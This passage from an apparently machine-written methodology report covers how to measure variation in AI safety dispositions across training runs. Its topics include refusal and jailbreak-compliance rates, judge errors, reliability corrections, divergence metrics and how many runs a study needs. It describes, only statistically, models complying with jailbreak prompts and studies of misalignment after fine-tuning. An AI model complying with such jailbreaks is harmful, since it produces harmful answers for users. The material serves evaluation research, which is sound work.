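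These sampling seeds control only the random choice of tokens, and each model keeps the same weights throughout. The flips therefore show how much disagreement to expect within a single training run, but they are no evidence about whether a second training run would refuse differently.

The percentage of prompts that flipped across the five seeds was:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
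|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Between 5 and 12% of prompts flipped at temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference. One reason is that the text still varied, probably because of rounding on the GPUs. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses on only 17.6% of prompts, compared with 73.4% for Llama. The other reason is that the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0, sometimes gave the same text different labels. Larsen isolated this effect by looking only at prompts with five identical responses. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. So at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero, or 11%, came from the judge alone. The share could be higher, because the judge can also label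 inconsistently when the responses differ slightly. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models.

Flip rates overstate the noise in an average. A prompt on which the model complies 10% of the time has a 41% chance of flipping in five samples, and the chance rises with each additional sample. Flip rates also depend on how responses are labeled. Across all temperatures and seeds, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

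Sampling noise matters a great deal when comparing runs prompt by prompt. At temperature 1.0, a single response from Llama got a different label from the majority of its five responses about 10% of the time. If two training runs are sampled once per prompt and disagree on 10% of prompts, sampling noise alone could explain the disagreement. Temperature zero reduces the noise but tests only the model's most probable response, so a model that complies one time in ten might appear to always refuse.

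### Reliability and Spearman's correction

Researchers often compare two models by their *response profiles*, the lists of their compliance rates on each prompt in a fixed set. The correlation between two profiles shows whether the models tend to comply with the same requests. Measurement noise brings this correlation closer to zero, so even the profiles of two identical models will correlate below 1.

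In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this. Let $S$ and $T$ be the true profiles of two models, and let $X = S + e$ and $Y = T + f$ be the measured ones. If the errors $e$ and $f$ are independent of each other and of the true profiles, they don't change the covariance, so $\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = \operatorname{Cov}(S,T)$. But they do increase the variances. The *reliability* of a profile is the share of its variance that is real, $\rho_X = \operatorname{Var}(S)/\operatorname{Var}(X)$, and likewise for $\rho_Y$. Then

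$$r_{XY} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S,T)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(X)\operatorname{Var}(Y)}} = r_{ST}\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{ST} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}}.$$

With an observed correlation of 0.72 and reliabilities of 0.90, the corrected correlation is $0.72/0.90 = 0.80$.

An experimenter can estimate a profile's reliability by computing one profile from the odd-numbered responses to each prompt and another from the even-numbered ones, then correlating the two. Because each uses only half the data, their correlation $h$ underestimates the reliability of the full profile. The Spearman–Brown formula, $\rho = 2h/(1+h)$, corrects for this. For example, a correlation of 0.82 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.90.

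*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* includes a good test of the method. The team post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base models with the same seeds, changing only how the work was divided among the GPUs. With 20 responses per prompt, the two versions of each model correlated at 0.945 on average. After the correction, the average was 0.9999, so sampling noise accounts for essentially the whole gap between 0.945 and 1. The corrected values for single pairs ranged from 0.997 to 1.004. Values slightly above 1 are an ordinary result of estimation error.

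The correction works badly when reliability is low because it magnifies small differences in the data. At a reliability of 0.30, observed correlations of 0.24 and 0.27 become 0.80 and 0.90. The correction also assumes that the two models' errors are independent, which may not be true of errors from the judge.

### Errors that the judge repeats

Suppose a judge detects 90% of compliant responses but labels 20% of refusals as compliance. A model that complies 20% of the time will score 34%, and one that complies 30% will score 41%, so the measured difference is 7 points instead of 10. As long as the judge has the same error rates on every run, these errors shrink the measured differences between runs but don't create false ones.

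A judge whose errors depend on the run is a more serious problem. If one run learns to refuse by changing the subject, and the judge labels this as compliance, that run will look less safe than the others. Shared errors can also make two runs look more alike than they are. Models that share a base model often give nearly identical responses, so the judge makes the same mistakes on both, and their profiles correlate partly because of those mistakes. Spearman's correction can't remove this effect, because the mistakes appear in both the odd and the even responses and are therefore treated as reliable signal.

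Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the judge's labels with human labels. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two of its authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models, without seeing the judge's labels or which model had written each response. Using the judge's labels, the correlation was 0.203 higher between models that shared a base model than between models that didn't. Using the human labels, it was 0.156 higher, with a wide 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.294. Shared judge errors may have inflated the difference somewhat, but they don't fully explain it.

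A separate audit covered another 1,200 responses. The team oversampled cases on which two judges disagreed, since those contain the most errors, and then weighted the results back to the natural mix. The main judge, a classifier called WildGuard, was right 88% of the time, while the team had predicted at least 90%. Its *Cohen's kappa* against the human labels, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.517, while the team had predicted at least 0.8. On jailbreak prompts, annotators labelled as refusals about 40% of the responses that WildGuard had labelled as compliance. The average compliance rate on these prompts was 53% by WildGuard's labels, and correcting for its false alarms lowers this to 28%. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare runs and still give a very inaccurate estimate of how often any of them complies.

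Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because both models may make the same mistake. Larsen had a second judge label the responses of two of the tested models. It agreed with Claude on 89.1% of labels, with a kappa of 0.62, but no human labelled any of the responses. Human labels can also be wrong. Cowling scored the robot's attempts by hand while knowing which network was running, and recordings later contradicted the score sheet in 2% of attempts.

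### The split-half test

Even with unlimited responses and a perfect judge, a run could stand out just because of the particular prompts in the test. An experimenter can check this by splitting the prompts in half and seeing whether the runs that comply most on one half also comply most on the other. This differs from the odd–even split above, which divides the responses to the same prompts and detects only sampling noise. Prompts that are very similar should go into the same half. If fifty prompts use one jailbreak template, putting 25 in each half would make the halves agree even if a run's weakness were limited to that template.

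In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half beat the average run by only 0.02 percentage points on the second, so their advantage on the first half came mostly from which images it happened to contain.

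Jordan's networks make nearly independent errors on different images. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the runs got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If the two were independent, 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. When all errors are independent, the variance of test accuracy follows the same formula as for fixed prompts, with $p_i$ now the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of such images would vary by only 0.033 points between runs. The spread of about a quarter of a point that Summers and Dinneen found among their image classifiers may also be largely due to the limited size of the test set.

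Seeds did matter in some of Jordan's other experiments. When networks were trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the estimated true standard deviation was 0.52 points. Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT on a paraphrase task gave 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimate was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. The sketch result is the most relevant to dispositions, because jailbreaks and other stress tests are also usually unlike most of the training data. Jordan's main result therefore gives little reason to expect runs to behave alike on those tests.

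A failed split-half test also doesn't show that the runs behave identically. Jordan's networks misclassify different images, even though they make about the same number of errors. Two chat models could likewise have the same overall refusal rate but comply with different requests, which matters if an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, ran the test on certified robustness instead of accuracy. An input is *certified robust* if a program can prove that no change to its pixels below a certain size would change the network's answer. Le and Cao trained ten networks with different seeds to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, and another ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They tried to certify 100 inputs per network and compared the results for the first 50 with those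 for the last 50.

The digit networks clearly passed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their share of certified inputs varied by up to 28.9 points. That share correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 between the two halves, depending on the permitted size of the change. On the Mars images, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, so a seed that looked robust on one half often didn't on the other.

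Le and Cao doubt that testing on more data would much reduce the variance in certified robustness. That seems right for the digits, where the choice of 100 inputs could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, compared with the 28.9 observed. It is less convincing for Mars. At the setting with the weakest correlation, the observed standard deviation was 5.9 points, and the choice of inputs alone could produce up to 4.9. If it did, subtracting the variances would leave a standard deviation of a little over 3 points for the seeds, too small to show up reliably with 50 inputs per half. Ten networks are also very few for estimating a correlation, and the 95% interval for the observed correlation of 0.31 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8. With 1,000 inputs instead of 100, real differences of the same size would give a correlation of about 0.7 between the halves.

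## Metrics for divergence between runs

After removing measurement noise, an experimenter still has to choose how to compare the runs. Suppose two runs of one recipe answer four harmful prompts, each always in the same way:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | refuses | refuses | complies | complies | 50% |
| Run B | complies | complies | refuses | refuses | 50% |

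The runs have the same average refusal rate but disagree on every prompt, and the correlation between their response profiles is −1. The average measures how often a disposition appears, while the profile shows which prompts elicit it. A developer needs the average to estimate how many harmful answers a model will give, but a tester who wants to reuse successful jailbreaks on a retrained model needs the profile.

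In the formulas below, $x_{ji}$ is the rate at which run $j$ shows the disposition on prompt $i$, $\bar x_j$ is that run's average over $n$ prompts, and $J$ is the number of runs.

### Spread of the average rates

The most common metric is the standard deviation of the averages,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(\bar x_j - \bar x)^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean over all runs. Many papers report the range instead, which is the highest average minus the lowest. The range tends to grow with the number of runs. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the expected range is 1.7 standard deviations for three runs, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. The 66-point range that McCoy and colleagues found among 100 copies of BERT is therefore not comparable with a range from three runs.

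Neither metric can detect a difference like the one between runs A and B. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured how much such metrics miss in practice. They fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa-large and Llama 3.2 3B, on twelve language-understanding tasks with ten seeds each. Their *consistency* metric is the share of test items on which two runs give the same answer, averaged over all 45 pairs of runs. On the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, RoBERTa's accuracy averaged 92.0%, with a standard deviation of only 0.06 points. (Bui and colleagues call this figure a variance, but their formula takes a square root.) Yet two runs gave different answers on 4.4% of the items on average, so more than a quarter of each run's mistakes were ones the other run didn't make.

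The choice of metric can also change which training method looks most stable. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) trained BERT on paraphrase recognition with five methods, most of them designed to reduce variation between seeds, using ten seeds for each. Mixout, which randomly resets some weights to their pretrained values during training, had the lowest standard deviation of scores. But it was the second least stable method by pairwise disagreement, the share of items on which two runs differ. The metrics agreed best when runs varied a lot. Du and Nguyen recommend starting with the standard deviation and adding finer metrics if it shows little variation.

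### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement between runs is hard to interpret because it depends on how accurate the runs are. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, two of Bui's Llama runs agreed on 81% of items, and two RoBERTa runs agreed on 87%. Llama was also less accurate (72% compared with 83%), which leaves more room for disagreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the general calculation for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For example, two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are unrelated.

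Cohen's kappa, which the report has already used for judges, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated runs with refusal rates $a$ and $b$. Runs A and B have $p_{\text{obs}} = 0$ and $p_{\text{exp}} = 0.5$, so $\kappa = -1$. For classifiers, $a$ and $b$ can be accuracies, and $p_{\text{obs}}$ can be the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses kappa in this form and calls it *error consistency*. Error consistency is about 0.53 for both models when computed from Bui's averages for BoolQ, so the difference in raw agreement reflects only the difference in accuracy.

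*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the share of responses that one run copies from another. If one run copies a share $c$ of the other's hits and misses and draws the rest at random with the same overall accuracy, then $\kappa = c$. The BoolQ value is what we would see if one run copied 53% of its hits and misses from the other.

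This interpretation requires the two runs to have equal rates. If one run refuses 90% of prompts and the other 50%, they can agree on at most 60%, so kappa can't exceed 0.2, even if the first run refuses everything the second does. If only one run refuses every prompt, kappa is 0, and if both do, it is undefined. This is a practical problem for safety-trained models, which may refuse almost all plainly harmful requests. Kappa estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and wider for accuracies near 0% or 100%.

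Kappa also requires a single label per prompt, but a chat model may comply with the same prompt only some of the time. If the experimenter labels each prompt by the majority response, two runs that comply 45% and 55% of the time count as disagreeing, while two that comply 55% and 100% of the time count as agreeing.

### Correlation of response profiles

Correlation avoids this by using the rates themselves. For runs $j$ and $k$ it is

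$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i (x_{ji}-\bar x_j)(x_{ki}-\bar x_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ji}-\bar x_j)^2\,\sum_i (x_{ki}-\bar x_k)^2}}.$$

Sampling noise lowers the correlation between runs, and Spearman's correction adjusts for that. Correlation doesn't measure how often the disposition appears, because the formula subtracts each run's average and divides by its spread. If one run complies exactly half as often as another on every prompt, their correlation is 1, so a report should also give each run's average rate.

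A high correlation may also be weak evidence that two runs are especially alike. Nearly every chat model refuses the bluntest requests and gives in to the strongest jailbreaks, so even unrelated models have similar profiles. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, models that differed in both pretraining data and pretraining run still correlated at 0.779 on average, so a correlation of 0.8 in that study is close to the baseline. An experimenter could raise the baseline by adding prompts that every model refuses and others that every model answers.

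One way to address this is to remove what the models have in common. Some of the study's prompts combine one of 91 attack templates with one of 300 harmful requests. For each model, the team estimated how well each template works and how readily the model answers each request, subtracted both effects, and correlated the residuals between models. A simpler method is to subtract each prompt's average over all runs, but this biases the correlations downward when there are few runs, because the residuals for each prompt sum to zero. With this method, $J$ unrelated runs will correlate at about $-1/(J-1)$, or −0.5 for three runs.

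### Reversed rankings, identification and clusters

People often use test results to rank things, such as attacks by success rate. A direct measure of whether a ranking carries over to another run is the *reversal rate*, the share of pairs of items that the two runs put in opposite orders:

$$R = \Pr\big[(x_{ji}-x_{ji'})(x_{ki}-x_{ki'}) < 0\big],$$

where $i$ and $i'$ are two items drawn at random. Without ties, identical rankings give 0, unrelated rankings give about 0.5, and $1-2R$ is the rank correlation known as Kendall's tau. The weakness of this metric is that it counts a reversal between attacks with success rates of 40% and 41% as much as one between 10% and 80%. If many items are nearly tied, noise alone can produce a high reversal rate. It is more informative to group the pairs by the size of the lead on the first run, as the jailbreak study does. Checking only whether the best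 attack stays the best is even more sensitive to near-ties.

*Identification accuracy* measures whether a run's profile is distinctive. The experimenter post-trains each base model twice, takes one model from each pair as a reference, and matches every remaining model to the reference whose profile correlates most strongly with its own. With $J$ pretraining runs, random guessing is right $1/J$ of the time. High accuracy, which the jailbreak study reaches with few prompts, means that the differences between pretraining runs persist through new post-training, but the differences may be small. With enough prompts, a stable pattern of one-point differences can identify a run, although no user would notice it. Once two sets of runs both reach 100% accuracy, the metric can't show whether one is more distinctive than the other.

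An experimenter who measures several traits can describe each run by a vector of scores, for example its rates of refusal, flattery and deception, and group the runs by distance. This can show whether runs resemble each other because they share a base model or because they share fine-tuning data, as researchers have tested with biases. The usual distance is

$$d_{jk}^2 = \sum_{l} \left(\frac{t_{jl}-t_{kl}}{s_l}\right)^2,$$

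where $t_{jl}$ is the score of run $j$ on trait $l$. The result depends on the scaling factor $s_l$. Dividing by each trait's standard deviation across runs gives all traits equal weight, including any on which the runs differ only by noise. Dividing by the measurement error gives such traits less influence. Two traits that measure nearly the same thing count twice under either choice.

Common clustering algorithms return groups even when the data has none, so the experimenter should check how often the groups would match the base models by chance. With two base models and three seeds each, the six resulting models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random split would match the base models perfectly one time in ten.

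### Divergence between token probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and two runs can differ in these probabilities without differing in their most likely answer. The standard metric is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For runs with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and a preceding text $c$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s \mid c)\,\log \frac{p_\theta(s \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid c)},$$

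where the sum is over all tokens $s$. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Fehlauer and colleagues average it over many texts and over pairs of runs with different seeds. They prefer it to correlating the probabilities that two models give to the actual next tokens. Two untrained models both treat all tokens as almost equally likely, but their correlation is near zero because only noise varies. Two models that know only how common each word is, and differ only in temperature, correlate almost perfectly despite having different distributions.

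The experiment covered five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and used 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The models come from Pythia, a suite of open models with saved checkpoints. Until about step 16, every run gives all tokens similar probabilities and the divergence hardly changes. From step 16 to 256, the runs learn how common each token is, and the divergence drops sharply. From step 256 to about 2,000, it rises sharply as the runs start to use context. The prediction loss keeps falling during this rise, so the runs get better at the same task while becoming less alike.

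After step 2,000 the runs slowly become more similar again. This phase begins at about the time the models form induction heads, the components for copying repeated text that Nanda mentioned. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, though their only evidence is that the two changes coincide. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they began, and on infrequent tokens the runs end further apart than they started. The phases were broadly the same when the team measured how strongly models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one.

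To judge whether a divergence is large, we need other divergences for comparison. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated KL from the probabilities that models give to 10,000 texts. The typical values, in bits per byte of text, were:

| Comparison | KL |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
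| Pythia 410M, different seeds | about 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two models of any type | 2.2 |

By this measure, changing the seed has about a quarter of the effect of fine-tuning. But the seed figure excludes two of the nine runs, seeds 3 and 4, because their training loss had spiked, so the value for a randomly chosen pair of runs is probably higher. Fehlauer and colleagues kept seed 3 from the same suite as one of their five seeds, so it appears in four of their ten pairs. One unusual run can therefore have a large effect on an average over pairs.

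The table also suggests that KL is a poor measure of dispositions. Developers often fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, but they quantize it to save memory, by storing its weights with less precision. Yet quantization changes the probabilities slightly more than fine-tuning does.

KL can be larger for a harmless difference in wording than for a difference that matters for safety. Suppose two runs always refuse a request, but one opens with "I" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, while the other does the reverse. The KL at the first token is 2.5 bits, although the runs have the same disposition. Now suppose two runs differ only at the token that decides whether they refuse or comply, and they comply with probability 0.1% and 2%. The second is 20 times as likely to comply, but the KL at that token is only 0.02 bits, about a hundredth of the KL in the first example. If the runs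 agree on the other 99 tokens of the response, the average falls to about 0.0002 bits per token, and averaging over all prompts dilutes it further if the difference appears on only a few of them.

KL also depends on the order of the runs. In the second example, exchanging them raises the value from 0.02 to 0.06 bits, and KL is infinite if the second run gives zero probability to a token that the first might produce. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids both problems by comparing each distribution, $p$ and $q$, with their average $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

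$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The maximum of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\ln 2$, or 1 with logarithms to base 2. Papers also report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses all three versions in different tables, so readers should check which one a number refers to. Like KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence can't distinguish a change of wording from a change of disposition.

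### Worst runs, quantiles and separate groups

With more than two runs, averaging over all pairs can hide a bad run. A developer releases a particular run, so the worst run is often more relevant than the average. But the worst result tends to get worse as the number of runs grows, and measurement noise usually makes it look worse than it is. Comparing the worst runs of two training recipes therefore requires the same number of runs for each recipe and fresh responses from the two worst runs. Quantiles, such as the compliance rate that 90% of runs stay below, depend less on the number of runs. Estimates of extreme quantiles are still rough, because the 90th percentile of ten runs depends on only the highest one or two.

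Means and standard deviations are especially misleading when runs form separate groups. Suppose five runs comply with 5% of harmful requests and five with 45%. The mean is 25% and the standard deviation is 21 points. A normal distribution with these values would put over a third of runs between 15% and 35%, but no run falls in that range. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found this pattern in models trained to add numbers and tested on longer numbers. At many model sizes, runs that differed only in seed fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. A researcher who trained one run at each size could see a sudden jump in ability or smooth improvement, depending on the seed.

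If a share $f$ of runs falls in one group and the groups differ by $g$, the gap contributes $f(1-f)g^2$ to the variance. A training method can therefore reduce the standard deviation by making one group rarer, without making the runs within either group more alike. When many runs fail, the standard deviation mostly measures how often training fails. In one experiment, Du and Nguyen deliberately raised the learning rate, and 9 to 13 of every 20 runs then failed, scoring no better than a model that always gives the most common answer.

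There are two common ways to test whether runs fall into separate groups. The first compares how well one normal distribution and a mixture of two fit the scores, with a penalty for the mixture's extra parameters. It can wrongly indicate two groups when the scores follow a single skewed distribution, as they may when many rates are near zero. The second, Hartigan's dip test, measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and that of the closest distribution with a single peak. It makes fewer assumptions but needs more runs, and neither test is very informative with only five. Runs that are just slow to learn can also look like a separate group unless the experimenter compares runs at the same loss.

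### Comparing dispositions with accuracy

A percentage point represents a different amount of change at different rates. If accuracy varies by 1 point between seeds and refusal by 10, it doesn't follow that refusal is ten times as path-dependent. The *log-odds* of a rate $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a rate of 95% to 96.9%, but a rate of 50% to 62.2%. The same shift in log-odds can therefore look more than six times as large for a disposition near 50% as for an accuracy near 95%.

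The choice of test items has a similar effect. Accuracy benchmarks usually include many questions that every run gets right, which reduces the spread. Safety researchers often increase it by looking for borderline prompts, where small differences between runs change the response. Some disposition scores aren't percentages. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, measured gender bias as a correlation, and a change of 0.1 in a correlation has no equivalent in points of accuracy.

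Some contrasts are too large for any of this to explain. Across McCoy's 100 BERT copies, the range in log-odds is about 0.09 on ordinary pairs. On the pairs with swapped nouns, the range is infinite because the lowest score was 0%.

In less extreme cases, the experimenter can divide the spread between runs by a difference on the same scale that already has a clear meaning, such as the difference between recipes. In the jailbreak study, the average compliance rates of the 25 pretraining data recipes had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A single model typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points, so the run mattered about as much as the choice of data. Comparing two recipes with one model each gave a different order from comparing their six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

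Dividing the variation between seeds by the variation between recipes makes accuracy and refusal comparable. If accuracy varies by 0.5 points between seeds and 2 points between recipes, the ratio is 0.25. If refusal varies by 4 points in both cases, the ratio is 1, so the seed matters more for refusal than for accuracy, relative to the choice of recipe. The ratios depend on which recipes the study includes, so both must be computed from the same set. A set of nearly identical recipes would make any seed effect look large.

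The other common yardstick is the effect of a known intervention, such as removing the safety examples from fine-tuning, or further training on harmless data, which can erode refusal. If removing the safety examples raises compliance by 20 points and the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, changing the seed typically shifts compliance by about a quarter as much. Researchers need to run several seeds with and without the intervention, or its measured effect will include the same variation between runs that it is being compared with. They also need to state the intervention's strength, since removing a tenth of the safety examples would have a much smaller effect than removing all of them.

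## How many runs are needed and what they cost

The number of runs a study needs depends on whether it aims to estimate a recipe's average disposition, estimate how much the disposition varies between runs, or find rare runs that turn out badly. The table gives the precision for each aim, assuming that runs are independent draws and, for the second and third columns, that scores are normally distributed. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the observed scores.

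| Runs | 95% margin of error for the average | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Chance of seeing a bad run if one in ten is bad | Bad-run rate still plausible if every run is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.0 $s$ | 0.45–32 $s$ | 19% | 78% |
| 3 | ± 2.5 $s$ | 0.52–6.3 $s$ | 27% | 63% |
| 5 | ± 1.2 $s$ | 0.60–2.9 $s$ | 41% | 45% |
| 10 | ± 0.72 $s$ | 0.69–1.8 $s$ | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | ± 0.47 $s$ | 0.76–1.5 $s$ | 88% | 14% |
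| 30 | ± 0.37 $s$ | 0.80–1.3 $s$ | 96% | 10% |

### Estimating an average

The average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation measured across those runs. The 95% margin is this error multiplied by a value from Student's t distribution, which is larger for small $n$ because few runs estimate $s$ only roughly. The multiplier is 4.3 for three runs and 2.3 for ten. If refusal rates have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the margin on the recipe's average is about 12 points with three runs and 3.6 with ten.

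Comparing two recipes takes more runs. The difference between two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation and $n$ is the number of runs per recipe. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, $\delta$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

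If $\sigma$ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per recipe. Detecting a 10-point difference takes four runs per recipe according to the formula, but five or six in practice, because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. Applying both post-training recipes to the same base models reduces these numbers if much of the variation comes from pretraining.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, propose a method for this kind of comparison that doesn't assume a normal distribution. Their *Multi-Bootstrap* randomly resamples both the runs and the test items, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average. The spread of these averages over many repetitions shows how uncertain the original average is, given the limited number of runs and test items. But the method can't make up for a lack of runs. With three runs, on average, one new set in nine consists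 of the same run three times, and the resulting standard error is about 18% smaller than $s/\sqrt{3}$, even with unlimited test items.

### Estimating the spread

If scores are normally distributed, $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation is therefore

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;<\; \sigma \;<\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}.$$

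For three runs, the two chi-squared values are 7.38 and 0.0506, so the interval for $\sigma$ runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. For ten runs they are 19.0 and 2.70, and the interval narrows to 0.69 to 1.8 times the estimate. These intervals are for the standard deviation of the observed scores. The between-run standard deviation left after subtracting sampling noise is even less certain.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained extra seeds of the Greek reasoning model because they had been comparing recipes as if rerunning one would give exactly the same score. They concluded that training variation was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote. Their three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 28. Even the low end is above the sampling error of a 1,000-question test, about 1.4 points, so the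 training variation is probably real, but with only three seeds, its size is nearly unknown.

The interval can also fail completely when runs form separate groups. Suppose nine in ten runs comply with 5% of harmful requests and the rest comply with 45%. The true standard deviation across runs is 12 points, but there is a 73% chance that three runs will all come from the larger group, and they would then differ only by sampling noise.

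Pooling helps when a study has many recipes but only a few runs of each. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) pretrained language models on 25 text corpora with three seeds each. Three runs give two degrees of freedom, so averaging the variances over 25 corpora gives 50, the same as 51 runs on one corpus. The interval is then 0.84 to 1.24 times the estimate. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* pooled runs in this way to check that a model pretrained for the paper resembled the released ones.

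Pooling assumes that the spread is the same for every corpus. The standard deviations of up to 2 points of accuracy that Magnusson and colleagues report for some corpora don't necessarily contradict this. Even if every corpus had the same spread, the largest of 25 estimates, each from three runs, would typically be about 1.9 times the true value.

### Finding rare bad runs

Suppose a share $q$ of runs is bad. The chance that $n$ independent runs are all good is $(1-q)^n$, so the chance of seeing at least one bad run is

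$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If one run in ten is bad, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run. If one in a hundred is bad, it takes 299. One study of misalignment after narrow fine-tuning used two seeds, which would reveal a one-in-ten failure only 19% of the time.

If all $n$ runs are good, the same formula gives an upper limit on the rate $q$ of bad runs. At the 95% level, this limit solves $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, so $q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. The limit is 26% for ten runs and close to $3/n$ for larger numbers of runs.

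van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, looked for outliers among fifty pretraining runs, ten at each of five model sizes. They flagged a run if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size, and they found two, both at the largest size, 410 million parameters. Two in fifty is 4%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 14%. At the largest size alone the rate is two in ten, and the interval runs from 3% to 56%. The outliers were seeds 3 and 4, the two runs whose training loss had spiked, so a team that trained only seeds 0, 1 and 2 would have seen neither.

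A run with a bad disposition may have no such spike, and then only a test of the disposition will find it. That test can be short if the bad runs are very different from the rest. With the compliance rates of 5% and 45% from the earlier example, an experimenter could collect 20 responses to varied prompts from each run and flag any run with at least five compliant responses. This catches 98% of the bad runs and wrongly flags about 0.3% of the good ones. Fresh responses from the flagged runs can then confirm the result. For a fixed budget, a search for rare runs should therefore use more runs and fewer responses per run than a study of the average.

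### Dividing a budget between runs and responses

When the aim is to estimate an average, there is a best number of responses per run. Suppose a study trains $n$ runs at a cost of $C$ each and collects $m$ responses from each run, at a cost of $c$ per response for generating and judging it. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the between-run variance and $\sigma_w^2$ the sampling variance of one response. The variance of the overall average is

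$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right).$$

A budget $B$ pays for $n = B/(C+cm)$ runs. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(C\sigma_b^2 + c\,\sigma_w^2 + c\,\sigma_b^2\,m + \frac{C\sigma_w^2}{m}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One grows with $m$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

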